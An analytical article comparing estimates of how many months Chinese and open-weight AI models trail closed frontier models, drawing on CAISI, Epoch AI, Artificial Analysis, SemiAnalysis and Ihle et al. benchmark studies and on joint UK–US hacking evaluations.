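Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to evaluate frontier models from China. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation that September, Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the findings would build support for a law banning DeepSeek on government devices.

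Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open models without the usual refusals, called the evaluation a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected mainly to its security findings, but also complained that nobody can reproduce its private benchmarks and that it lacks comparisons with other open models. The last complaint is only partly right, because CAISI left out Llama and Mistral but included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. CAISI's later Kimi evaluation showed Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of gpt-oss on seven of eight tests, a result the agency would be unlikely to publish if it wanted only to discredit Chinese models.

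A political motive could most easily affect the estimate through the choice and weighting of tests. But CAISI's lag estimates are not very different from what the Chinese developers concede. DeepSeek put V4 Pro's reasoning three to six months behind the best models, and CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 is at the top of that range.

### Private tests, budgets and the plain harness

The private tests account for less of the gap than critics of their secrecy suggest. Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro's average gap to GPT-5.5 falls from 20 points to 13, and most of the remaining gap comes from the hacking challenges, which are public. V4 Pro still trails Opus 4.6 without the private tests, but by 4 points instead of 8.

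Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI runs coding tasks. Its agent is a simple loop that gives the model a command line and a fixed number of tokens, while developers train their models to work in richer harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert want testers to run each model with its preferred harness and prompts. They point out that some benchmarks suggest AI can't yet port an application to another programming language, although Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, has already moved from Zig to Rust in a million-line change.

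CAISI used the same agent and the same token budgets for every model to make the results comparable. On PortBench and the hacking challenges, the limit was a million weighted tokens per task. This cap hurts models that write at length, but it's unclear how much of the gap a looser cap or a better harness would close. American models also lose some performance in a plain harness. When Epoch AI changed the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the largest effect it found was 15 points, for Kimi K2 Thinking. If V4 Pro gained that much on PortBench and GPT-5.5 gained nothing, V4 Pro would still be 19 points behind.

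Brand and Lambert disagree about the true gap. Brand, who wrote most of their criticism, thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does, though both consider the benchmarks imperfect.

CAISI ran the Chinese models itself, so poor hosting by an outside provider can't explain the gap. It has also been fairly open about its method, publishing the formula, the weights it used in May and most of the scores, enough for the rough check above. In May it promised a more detailed account of the method, and the appendix to its July report explains how it draws the trend lines. Neither the May publication nor the July report includes the task-by-task results that outsiders would need to refit the statistical model with other weights.

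## Lag on composite indexes

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each maintain an index that combines many tests, and they publish scores for hundreds of models, so anyone can calculate a lag. The resulting lags differ from CAISI's and from each other. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but the model is 2.2 months behind on the version of Artificial Analysis's index current in June 2026.

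### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, as CAISI's estimate does, but Epoch fits it to whole benchmark scores instead of passes and failures on single tasks. It also gives every benchmark a slope, which CAISI's version leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model of capability C should score as follows on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α:

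expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

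A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and takes scores for the others from outside leaderboards.

Some scores come from developers' own reports, so developers can affect the index by choosing which results to report. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this but argues that its own runs and the independent leaderboards limit the effect, because they publish results whether or not a model does well. It also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate their models.

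### Three, four, six or seven months

Epoch has published several average lags, which differ in the models they compare, the period they cover and the rule for catching up:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models against the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 7 |
| Open-weight against closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 |
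| The same, with a stricter rule for catching up | January to May 2026 | 6 months | 8 |
| Chinese against American models | Since 2023 | 7 months | – |

Epoch AI's four-month and six-month figures come from the same data. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took that day's best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

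The two rules give different results for Kimi K2.6. Its ECI is 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least six months behind at the end of May. But its 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could plausibly be as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and the looser rule counts it as a match.

The looser rule is also more lenient toward models with uncertain scores. If the difference between two models has a standard error of s points and follows a normal distribution, the open model counts as level when it trails by up to about 1.645 × s. With a standard error of 1.5 points, that is about 2.5 points. The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 2.5 points equals about two months of progress, the same as the difference between Epoch's two figures.

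At that rate of progress, the 8-point gap corresponds to 8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months. The six-month figure therefore fits the gap better than the four-month headline figure and is closer to CAISI's six to eight months.

The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The 90% interval for the earlier estimate, 1.1 to 5.3 months, already included four. Epoch AI also used a different method in 2025, averaging the delay over capability levels instead of days, and the two methods can give different answers on the same data.

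Chinese models lag further behind than open-weight models as a group, partly because that group includes American models. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Chinese models have been between four and 14 months behind, according to Epoch. The 14-month lag probably dates from early in the period, since Chinese models took about that long to catch up with GPT-4, which they did with DeepSeek-V2. Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, so the two lags should be similar for 2026 if both are measured with the same rule for catching up.

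Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their strongest models, which keeps them out of the index. In October 2025, the estimate was too long because strong new open models such as MiniMax-M2 didn't yet have enough scores to qualify for the index.

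Old scores can also change. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had an ECI of 139.6 in the data Epoch AI published in October 2025 and 142.2 in the data from May 2026. Epoch fits all the models together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others. The method has also changed since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. The paper assumed that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, while the current method uses the S-shaped curve above.

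Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated its estimate of the overall lag since May, so the four-month average doesn't cover Kimi K3 or later models. *Open-weight models*, its list of findings to the end of October 2026, has newer estimates only for single skills. Open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months behind at hacking.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

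The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, all of which Artificial Analysis runs itself, including those that others wrote. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow, whereas CAISI caps the tokens for each task. Nearly all the testing is in English, so Chinese models get no credit for their ability in Chinese.

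AI models grade AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects that makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis uses Claude, GPT and Gemini models as judges to limit the effect of any one family's bias toward its own output. None of the judges is Chinese, so any remaining bias of this kind would help only American developers.

Version 5 came out on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one had widened from 3 points on the previous version to 12. It counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights. Four tests account for almost all of the gap between Kimi and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5:

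| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (hard academic questions) | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | – | – | about 0.5 |
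| Whole index | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

The last column is the difference between the two scores multiplied by the weight, and the figure for the other five tests is the remainder of the 12 points. Kimi and Opus score nearly the same on those five tests, which make up half of the index, and Kimi has the highest score of any model on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, attributes the wider gap mainly to the move to private questions, which removed the gains models had made by practising on public ones. The breakdown only partly supports this. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, but more than half of the gap comes from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are not among them. Most of the rest comes from FrontierCode and CritPt, which are private.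 Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers have had little time to practise on it, but it may also be a hard test of something Kimi does badly.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of its index since January 2026, counting minor corrections. It drops tests that have become too easy and adds harder ones, so the same score means something different from one version to the next.

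Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, released in July 2025, had a score of 57 in Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Early the next year the leader, GPT-5.2, had only 51, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains. Later figures come from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and from the October announcement:

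| Index version | In use from | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Qwen3 235B | 57 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |

The scores in the table can't sensibly be read as a single scale, because that would put Qwen3 one point behind Opus 5.5, a model more than a year newer, and Fable 5.1 seven points behind its own predecessor.

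A revision can also widen the score gaps between models. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 points apart on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference grew from 20 points to 29. If the new tests had widened every gap by the same factor, 1.5 to 2, the 3-point gap between open and closed models would have grown to between 4 and 6 points. It grew to 12, so the new mix of tests put the best open model further behind than a uniform widening would have.

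Kimi K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by September, partly because newer American models overtook it. Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of tests twice in September, which could have moved K3 up or down. Rankings also depend on how many models each company releases. When version 5 of the index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places.

The revisions are defensible, since an index of tests that every strong model passes could not separate those models. datamager, who recalculated the index from its components, calls the revisions deliberate choices and credits Artificial Analysis with publishing the results of each test, which lets outsiders check how much a change of weights affects the index.

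### Lags on Artificial Analysis's scores

To compare models over time, yaroslavvb applied version 4.1 to all of them. For each of the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier one, yaroslavvb measured the lag behind the first closed model with at least the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026 it had fallen to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4.

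The 9.8-month peak is doubtful. Version 4.1 uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, and older models score so low on them that small differences decide which closed model counts as the match. DeepSeek V3 was matched with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. V3 was well ahead of it on Epoch's index, 132.3 to 126.8, and the closed frontier first passed V3's level there with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. That makes the lag about three and a half months. The apparent improvement since 2024 may therefore come largely from using 2026 tests to judge 2024 models.

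The recent lags are also much shorter than CAISI's estimates for the same two models. CAISI gives a lot of weight to hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro is weak, and version 4.1 had no tests like these. CAISI's token caps may also have widened the difference.

Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 to deal with the changing tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's tests. According to IT之家, the index covers models since November 2022 and borrows from Epoch's method.

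Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to measure the lag on 3 December:

| Model | Progress Index | First closed model at that level | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

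Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier, was about six months behind. On the days their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days, DeepSeek R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and K3.1 Pro by 64. The lag shrank with each of the three Chinese models, but these are only a few flagship models, each measured on the day when its lag was shortest. Raschka also points out that the closed developers may have reached these levels earlier with private models.

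These lags apply to the best open-weight model, which few people can run on their own machines. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware, a Mozilla hardware chart puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor 23 points below.

### An 18-point gap and a three-month lag

By early December Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, up from 46 after a small revision of the tests. An 18-point gap is more than twice the distance between Opus 5.5 and Google's best model in October. It seems hard to square with a lag of three months, but the events of the autumn show how both can be true:

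| Date (2026) | What changed | Best closed model | Best downloadable model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Version 5 comes out | 58 | 32 | 26 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| By 3 December | Fable 5.2 takes the lead | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap in points more than halved in a day when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and grew by half when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The lag in time was less volatile because it is measured from 1 September, when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level on the Progress Index, and the release of Fable 5.2 did not change that date.

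If Fable 5.1 was also the first closed model to reach Kimi's level on the Intelligence Index, then closed models gained 18 points in 93 days, or about six points a month. In Raschka's figures for the Progress Index, Ergo is 14 points behind Kimi, which corresponds to 84 days, and Kimi is 31 points behind Fable 5.2, which corresponds to 93 days. These figures suggest that closed models improved about twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer, so each month of lag now corresponds to a larger gap in points.

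The 18 points and the 93 days come from different indexes. If some closed model older than Fable 5.1 scores 47 on version 5, the lag on that index is longer than three months. The Progress Index uses more tests than the nine in version 5, so it may be less sensitive to the tests on which Kimi does worst.

### User votes on Arena

Arena ranks models by users' votes, so its rankings measure preference. Its ratings use the same 400-point scale as CAISI's scores, on which a 30-point lead means winning only about 54% of head-to-head votes, ignoring ties. A model can therefore rank clearly first while nearly half of voters prefer its rival.

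The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that closed models led Arena's votes by a very wide margin in 2023, and that the best open models kept pace with them for nearly a year after DeepSeek R1. Closed models pulled ahead again in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.

Kimi K3's first place in Arena's web-development ranking in July reflects a real strength, but voters compare finished web pages and rarely inspect the code behind them. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% on it, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5. Epoch leaves Arena's web-development ratings out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

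## Dating when open models pass earlier scores

Composite indexes shift whenever their makers swap tests, so lags from different years are hard to compare. Two studies in 2026 dated when open models passed scores that closed models had reached earlier, but their findings about the trend conflict. In May, *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) timed each benchmark separately and found that the lag had been growing since January 2025. In August, SemiAnalysis averaged a few tests into one score for each era of AI and found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

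### An early attempt with one test

Håvard Ihle runs WeirdML, which tests whether a model can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. In one task, the program has to learn to recognise digits from only 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones. The model submits a program, sees its output and accuracy, and can revise it four times. Its score is the best of the five attempts. Ihle averages the results over 17 tasks, usually with at least five runs of each. He describes six tasks in full on the benchmark's website, *WeirdML*, and keeps the details of the rest hidden.

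By the summer of 2025 Ihle had run nearly every major model since GPT-4 on WeirdML. The first open model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Two months later OpenAI's o1-preview moved the frontier again. DeepSeek R1, released four months after that, scored lower than o1-preview, as did the improved R1 of May 2025. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 scored about the same as DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched it, and Ihle concluded that the gap did not seem to be shrinking.

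That conclusion rested on one benchmark and one closed model that no open model had matched, and Ihle called it tentative. However, R1 matched o1-preview on several other tests when it was released.

### A clock for every threshold

The 2026 study applied the same idea to 17 benchmarks, mostly with data from Epoch AI's collection. Ihle and colleagues divided most benchmarks into steps of 5%, starting at 5%. For each step, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, R1 was the first open-weight model to reach several steps, 4.3 months after o1-preview became the first closed model to reach them. Each of these gaps is one data point, and there are about 110 in all. If the same two models set the gap for several steps on a benchmark, they count only once.

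The study dates each reading to the open model's release, so it measures a backward-looking lag, though not quite the one that Raschka and CAISI measure. Suppose five closed models reach 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% in successive months. Three months after the last of them, a new open model raises the best open score from below 50% to 70%. The study would record lags of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 months, an average of 5. Raschka would compare the open model only with the closed model that first reached 70%, and get 3 months.

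On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K2.5 scored below Grok 4, which was then about six months old. The study still recorded a lag of ten months, because Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to pass a lower score that a closed model had reached ten months earlier. The study therefore measures how long users of open models waited for each step of progress, which is reasonable but gives longer lags than comparing models on release day.

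By late May 2026 the lag was 8 to 10 months on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. It had been shortest on both sets around the release of R1 in January 2025. A different measure also had a low point around then. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between closed and open models at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 points by July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

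Ihle and colleagues repeated the analysis with only Chinese open models and got almost the same curve from July 2024 onward. Before July 2024, the Chinese lag was notably longer because the best open models were not Chinese.

The paper reports the same trend in two sets of benchmarks with no test in common, which it says suggests, but doesn't demonstrate, that the trend is real. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few models appear in both sets. R1, a surprisingly strong release, would have pulled both curves down at the same time even if the tests were otherwise unrelated.

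### Why the private lag is longer

Ihle and colleagues suspect that open developers leave some test questions in their training data, train towards the tests, or both, which would shorten the lag on public tests. They also speculate, without testing it, that the gap on real work is even larger than on private tests, because every developer trains on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, while the big closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

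The private and public benchmarks also differ in content. The private set includes research mathematics, grid puzzles, long stories and WeirdML's odd programming problems, while the public set is mostly exam questions and more ordinary coding. When Ihle and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by skill instead, reasoning had the longest lag. But all three reasoning tests are private, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the skill or the secrecy caused the longer lag.

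The quality of the scores also varies. An audit of the 17 benchmarks, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the authors lightly edited, found that a single independent tester had run every model in a comparable way on only six: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tests of long tasks. The others have various problems:

| Benchmark | Set | Problem | Likely effect on the lag |
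|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | Every open model that stopped a clock has a self-reported score | Too short |
| GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | Public | Many scores come from developers or outside submissions, with different settings | Unclear |
| Aider Polyglot | Public | Settings differ between models | Unclear |
| FrontierMath and its Tier 4 | Private | OpenAI has most of the problems | Too long |
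| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Private | Closed developers' servers receive the puzzles during testing | Too long |
| FictionLiveBench | Private | Nobody has documented how it marks answers | Unclear |

These problems tend to widen the difference between the private and public sets. Four of the eight private tests may overstate the lag, and at least one public test probably understates it. If a closed model scores too high because its developer has seen the questions, the measured lag starts too early.

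The size of this effect is doubtful, though. OpenAI's access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath's Tier 4. ARC Prize tests open models through their developers' own services where it can, not through outside hosts as the audit assumed, so a leak could help those models too.

Faulty hosting also delays the date when open models are recorded as passing earlier scores. This should affect private tests more than public ones, because Ihle, METR and Epoch AI all use outside hosts to keep their private questions from the developers.

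### Missing models, judgement calls and luck

A clock is accurate only if the benchmark's owner tested the models that mattered. ARC Prize, for example, had not tested DeepSeek V4 Pro when the study came out. CAISI had measured it at 46% on ARC-AGI-2, but Ihle left that figure out because CAISI's setup differs from ARC Prize's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% in ARC Prize's test and 63% in CAISI's.

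The omission could add three months to the measured gap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% in November 2025, and V4 Pro came out in April 2026, so including CAISI's figure would put the gap at five months. If the figure stays out and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the next open model to pass 31%, the gap is eight months.

Ihle and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by rejecting any data point that would probably have changed much if a missing model had been included. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these decisions, then overruled it in some cases, always to include a data point it had rejected. Different judges could reasonably have picked different points. The team published the data, the code and Claude's reasons, so anyone can redo the selection.

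Missing models are probably a bigger problem for the recent private lag than for the older parts of the curve. When the study came out, METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, a version of Kimi K2 that was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each benchmark has only six or seven data points on average, spread over about three years, so the most recent part of the private curve depends on a few releases.

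Luck can also lengthen the lag. The first model past a threshold tends to be one that scored above its true level by chance, and this is more likely to happen on the side with more models in the test. Suppose every score has a standard error of 3 points. The best result from two equally able models will be about 1.7 points above their true level on average, and the best from five will be about 3.5 points above it. If testers ran five closed models and two open ones, luck would raise the best closed score by 1.8 points more than the best open score. On a benchmark where closed models gain 3 points a month, that adds 0.6 months to the lag. This is too little to explain a private lag of 8 to 10 months, and it would explain a growing lag only if the imbalance had grown too.

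### Three eras of AI

SemiAnalysis divides the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work), each with its own tests, and rejects a single long trend line. In its account, a closed lab makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then other developers work out how it was done and close the gap.

For each era, SemiAnalysis picked the leading closed and open models and a small set of tests. It scaled the results to make the era's best score 100, then averaged them with equal weights. It ran most of the tests itself and took the rest from Artificial Analysis and the DeepSWE leaderboard. SemiAnalysis served the open models with their developers' recommended settings, so bad hosting is less of a concern here than in Ihle's data. Florian Brand, who had criticised CAISI's choice of tests, helped choose the tests and models.

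In 2023, the open model Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap of 35.8 points. When R1 followed o1, the gap was only 12.1 points. The table shows how long open models took to pass the closed model that SemiAnalysis treats as the starting point of each era, with GPT-5.2 as an alternative start for the third. The 17 months are counted from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release to developers in March 2023. The last column divides each catch-up time by SemiAnalysis's average interval between frontier releases, which was 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

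| Era | Closed model | Open model that passed it | Months | Frontier releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 17 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 | 3.6 |

SemiAnalysis calls the halving of catch-up time "remarkably consistent", but its three eras allow only two comparisons. Catch-up time fell by half from the first era to the second and by 44% from the second to the third. The second fall is only 29% if the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because experts generally date the era from that model, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

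The lag also hasn't shrunk when measured in frontier releases. Open models caught up after two or three frontier releases in 2024, and after about three or four in 2026. A release in 2026 may be a smaller step than one in 2023, so this doesn't prove that open models are losing ground, but it suggests that a month of lag now covers more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind, "less months than before, but the months are denser now".

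Passing an era's first model is also easier than reaching the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

All four agentic tests are public: Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (web research), τ³-banking (customer service at a bank) and DeepSWE (software engineering). SemiAnalysis chose recent tests to limit memorisation, but it acknowledges that developers can easily train on close imitations of public tasks. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on the agentic composite, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's products around the model are better and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

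### How the two trends come apart

The studies nearly agree about the present. SemiAnalysis's 4.8 and 6 months are close to the 4 to 6 months that Ihle and colleagues found on public tests. Most of the disagreement about the trend comes from how each dates the past, and o1 is the clearest case:

- Ihle and colleagues count the thresholds that R1 passed in January 2025, and the clocks read 4.3 months.
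- SemiAnalysis waits until an open model beats o1 on its average of several tests. R1 fell 12.1 points short, so the clock runs on to May 2025 and reads 8.5 months.
- On WeirdML alone, the clock was still running after 11 months.

R1 marks the shortest lag in one study, while in the other the catch-up was still unfinished. If the lag was about four months in early 2025, a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests is a small increase, but if it was 8.5 months, a lag of 4.8 months is a large fall.

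SemiAnalysis may also have counted from too early a date. It measures its 8.5 months from the release of o1-preview in September 2024, but it mostly calls the model o1, and OpenAI released the full o1 that December. If the score to beat was the full model's, catching up in the reasoning era took just under six months, about as long as catching up with GPT-5.2 took in the agentic era.

The first era is even more sensitive to the starting point. SemiAnalysis credits Llama 3.1 405B with passing GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama's score of 86 was more than ten points higher, so a weaker open model that SemiAnalysis didn't test may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. Epoch AI compared the same model with the much stronger GPT-4 and found a gap of 16 months, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. If Llama was level with GPT-4, an earlier open model had probably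 already reached GPT-3.5's level.

SemiAnalysis's own data also support a much shorter figure for that era. SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 in December 2024, as having matched GPT-4o, which scored 95.5 and came out about seven months earlier, in May. With GPT-4o as the starting point, the catch-up times for the three eras are 7, 8.5 and 4.8 months, so they do not halve.

Ihle's trend also depends on its starting point. R1 is the lowest point on the curve, so any line from it will slope upwards. In November 2024, two months before R1, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. A line from that estimate to the gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests would slope gently downwards, although the two figures come from different methods.

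The measured lag also depends on which skills are tested. In June, Dborin measured it separately on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. In coding it fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the others it rose moderately, and the average stayed almost flat at just under five months. SemiAnalysis's agentic tests lean towards coding and computer work, where open models have gained most, while half of Ihle's private tests are FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. Each study therefore gives the most weight to skills that support its own conclusion, though probably not on purpose.

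The lag doesn't always widen on private tests either. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models' lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Newer results for two of Ihle's private tests are also mixed. Kimi K3 scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, five months after Opus 4.6 had scored about 69%, so it was at least five months behind. In Epoch AI's early FrontierMath results, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Both comparisons were made at K3's release, and comparisons at an open model's release tend to give shorter lags than Ihle's method. The results are compatible with a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests by Ihle's method, but they don't suggest that the lag kept growing after May.

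## Tests of cyber skills, code review and long tasks

Outside testers supply almost all the evidence on how well Chinese models can hack, because the developers rarely publish scores for it. Moonshot left cybersecurity out of Kimi K3's launch table, and CAISI found no hacking scores from Z.ai for GLM-5.2. General scores are a poor substitute for hacking tests. Artificial Analysis gave K3 a general score of 57 in July, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. In the hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI published the same month, K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models.

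### Kimi K3 in the joint test

The two institutes ran two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser and gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts at The Last Ones.

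| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | step 17 | step 11 | step 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 (best two) |

The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reported them from the institutes' chart.

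K3's zero at the highest level is unlikely to be bad luck. Even with a true success rate of 10%, it would fail all 41 tasks only about 1% of the time (0.9⁴¹ ≈ 0.013). The result on The Last Ones is much less precise, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They tested exploit writing on a single piece of software, and The Last Ones has no active defenders. As in CAISI's GLM-5.2 evaluation, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so the gap between what customers could do with the American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in the table. Refusals don't explain the Chinese models' low scores. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

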